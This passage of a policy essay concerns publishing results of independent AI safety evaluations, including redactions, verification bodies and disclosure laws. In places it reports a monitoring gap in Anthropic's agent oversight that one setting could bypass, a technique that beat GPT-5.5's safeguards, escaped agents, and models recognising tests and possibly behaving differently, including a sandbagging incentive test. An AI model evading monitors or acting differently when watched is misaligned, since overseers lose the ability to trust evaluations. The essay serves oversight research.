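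In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and changing one setting removed the label. An outsider testing the finished model would probably never have found this gap.

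In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting such evaluators permanently. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge.

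A question soon arose about how much these evaluators could publish. Amodei had proposed letting companies remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

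For the November assessment, METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In its spring assessment of four companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had been able to state that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where noted. The two cases show that an honest notice about redactions can't replace the evidence, since readers of the November assessment still have to rely mostly on METR's judgement. They don't prove that deeper access leads to more redaction, because the subjects of the assessments differed.

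Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR's reviews of Anthropic shouldn't reassure the public, because METR has social ties to AI companies and too few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. These are fair concerns, although METR takes no payment for its evaluations and has criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the part it reviewed did not adequately support its own conclusion.

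*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets out four options for what to publish about an embedded assessment: nothing, a statement that it took place, a summary, or a detailed report. It warns that publishing only the statement could create "a false sense of security" and recommends detailed reports at least every three months. State institutes could adopt the same rule for their own tests.

### Licensed testers and disclosure laws

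Some legislators want licensed private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check AI systems against set requirements. These bodies could be more independent of ministers than AISI or CAISI, but they would know less about secret threats and might depend on fees from the companies they check. To reduce that dependence, Kalkar and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations in this field, propose that companies pay into a shared fund instead of hiring their own checkers.

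Under one proposal, the company and an oversight body would see the full report, and the public would get a statement of what the checkers examined, the overall result and its limits. Checkers could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't improve its result by withholding information.

California passed a law on designating these organisations in September 2026, but it doesn't require developers to use one. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five of them. A federal bill introduced in July would require large developers to undergo checks every six months.

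Existing laws make some information public. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model, including the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A developer that redacts information must describe what kind it removed and why, as far as it safely can. New York's upcoming rules are similar, and Illinois's law requires developers to publish their approach to using outside assessors.

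Under the European Union's code of practice, developers give regulators full reports on their models and publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce serious risks. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a think tank guide, notes that the California, New York and EU rules also call for reports on the risks of companies' internal use of AI. California's reports go to a state emergency office, not to the public.

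All these duties fall on developers, and none of these laws requires AISI or CAISI to publish anything. A company could probably comply with SB 53 by mentioning that CAISI took part in its assessments, without publishing what CAISI found.

### Misuse, lost trust and lost access

Attackers who compare even short records might learn which company has the weakest safeguards. Delaying publication helps only if the developer can fix the flaw.

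AISI has shown that it can report a safeguard's failure without revealing the prompts that beat it. OpenAI describes an AISI evaluation of GPT-5.5 in which experts found a single technique that got past the safeguards on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. This is an exception, since AISI usually says nothing about the safeguards on named models.

Openness may also make people trust AI less, as descriptions of its problems did in the British experiment on public services. If a register revealed that most tests last two weeks and leave out biology, many people would probably be less reassured than they are now, and justifiably so. A better sign of success would be people worrying less about models with thorough tests and confirmed repairs than about models without them.

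The threat to voluntary access is harder to address. A developer that knows every test will produce a public page may refuse to take part, or may share less. Anthropic's redactions in November suggest that sharing less for publication may be the more common response. A public register would make outright refusals embarrassing but would do little about developers that take part and share less.

An institute could reduce the pressure by asking every developer for the same short page and keeping the result fairly coarse, such as "serious hazard found" or "none found". Economic research on certification suggests that more companies accept a rough grade than an exact score. But the institute should be specific about the model version, the time spent, the scope and the retest, because readers can't interpret the grade without them. These requirements would be easier to insist on if AISI had a statutory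 footing.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Rost doubts that disclosure can work at all once overseers can't fully assess the system in front of them. The paper asks the same six questions of six arrangements for governing AI, including American sentencing software, medical devices, the EU's AI Act and companies' voluntary commitments. One of the six is an analogy, the international inspection of nuclear material. Rost, who heads an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, rates each answer as strong, adequate, strained or failing. AISI's ratings are:

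| Question | Rating | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: does it justify its decisions in terms the public could accept? | Strained | Ministers created it without a law and changed its mandate |
| Accountability: does someone have to explain their conduct and face consequences? | Adequate | It publishes reports and MPs can question it, but nobody has to report refusals |
| Corrigibility: can an outside body correct or stop the AI system? | Failing | It can't require changes or block a release |
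| Non-domination: can affected people challenge decisions? | Strained | Developers can withdraw their cooperation at any time |
| Subsidiarity: does authority sit at the right level? | Adequate | It works with institutes abroad, though that network is fragile |
| Resilience: would it cope with a shock? | Strained | No law protects it and nothing would replace it |

Rost did all the rating alone, using a framework from Rost's own earlier paper, and acknowledges that other analysts might disagree. Six cases also can't show whether the problems come from more capable AI or from weaker institutions. The paper dates from April 2026, before AISI published the account of its escaped agents and before the White House obstructed its access.

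Rost's argument about when disclosure helps matters more here than the ratings. A court can order a company to publish a secret sentencing formula, and any statistician can then check it. But advanced models can often detect a test, with around 80% accuracy in research Rost cites, and may then behave differently. If they do, publishing everything the testers saw won't show how the models behave outside the test.

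This serious limit doesn't affect every part of the record. The public can learn whether a developer refused a test or tried to block a report without anyone understanding the model. Bad results are also more reliable evidence than good ones. A model that breaks into a well-defended network clearly can do so, whether or not it knew about the test, but one that fails may have been unable to or may have been holding back.

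Testers can sometimes show readers signs that a model recognised it was being tested. In a test OpenAI describes, Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose by letting it know that high scores might lead to retraining or stop its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its behaviour in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples. A reader who saw only the correct answers would be more reassured than one who saw both results.
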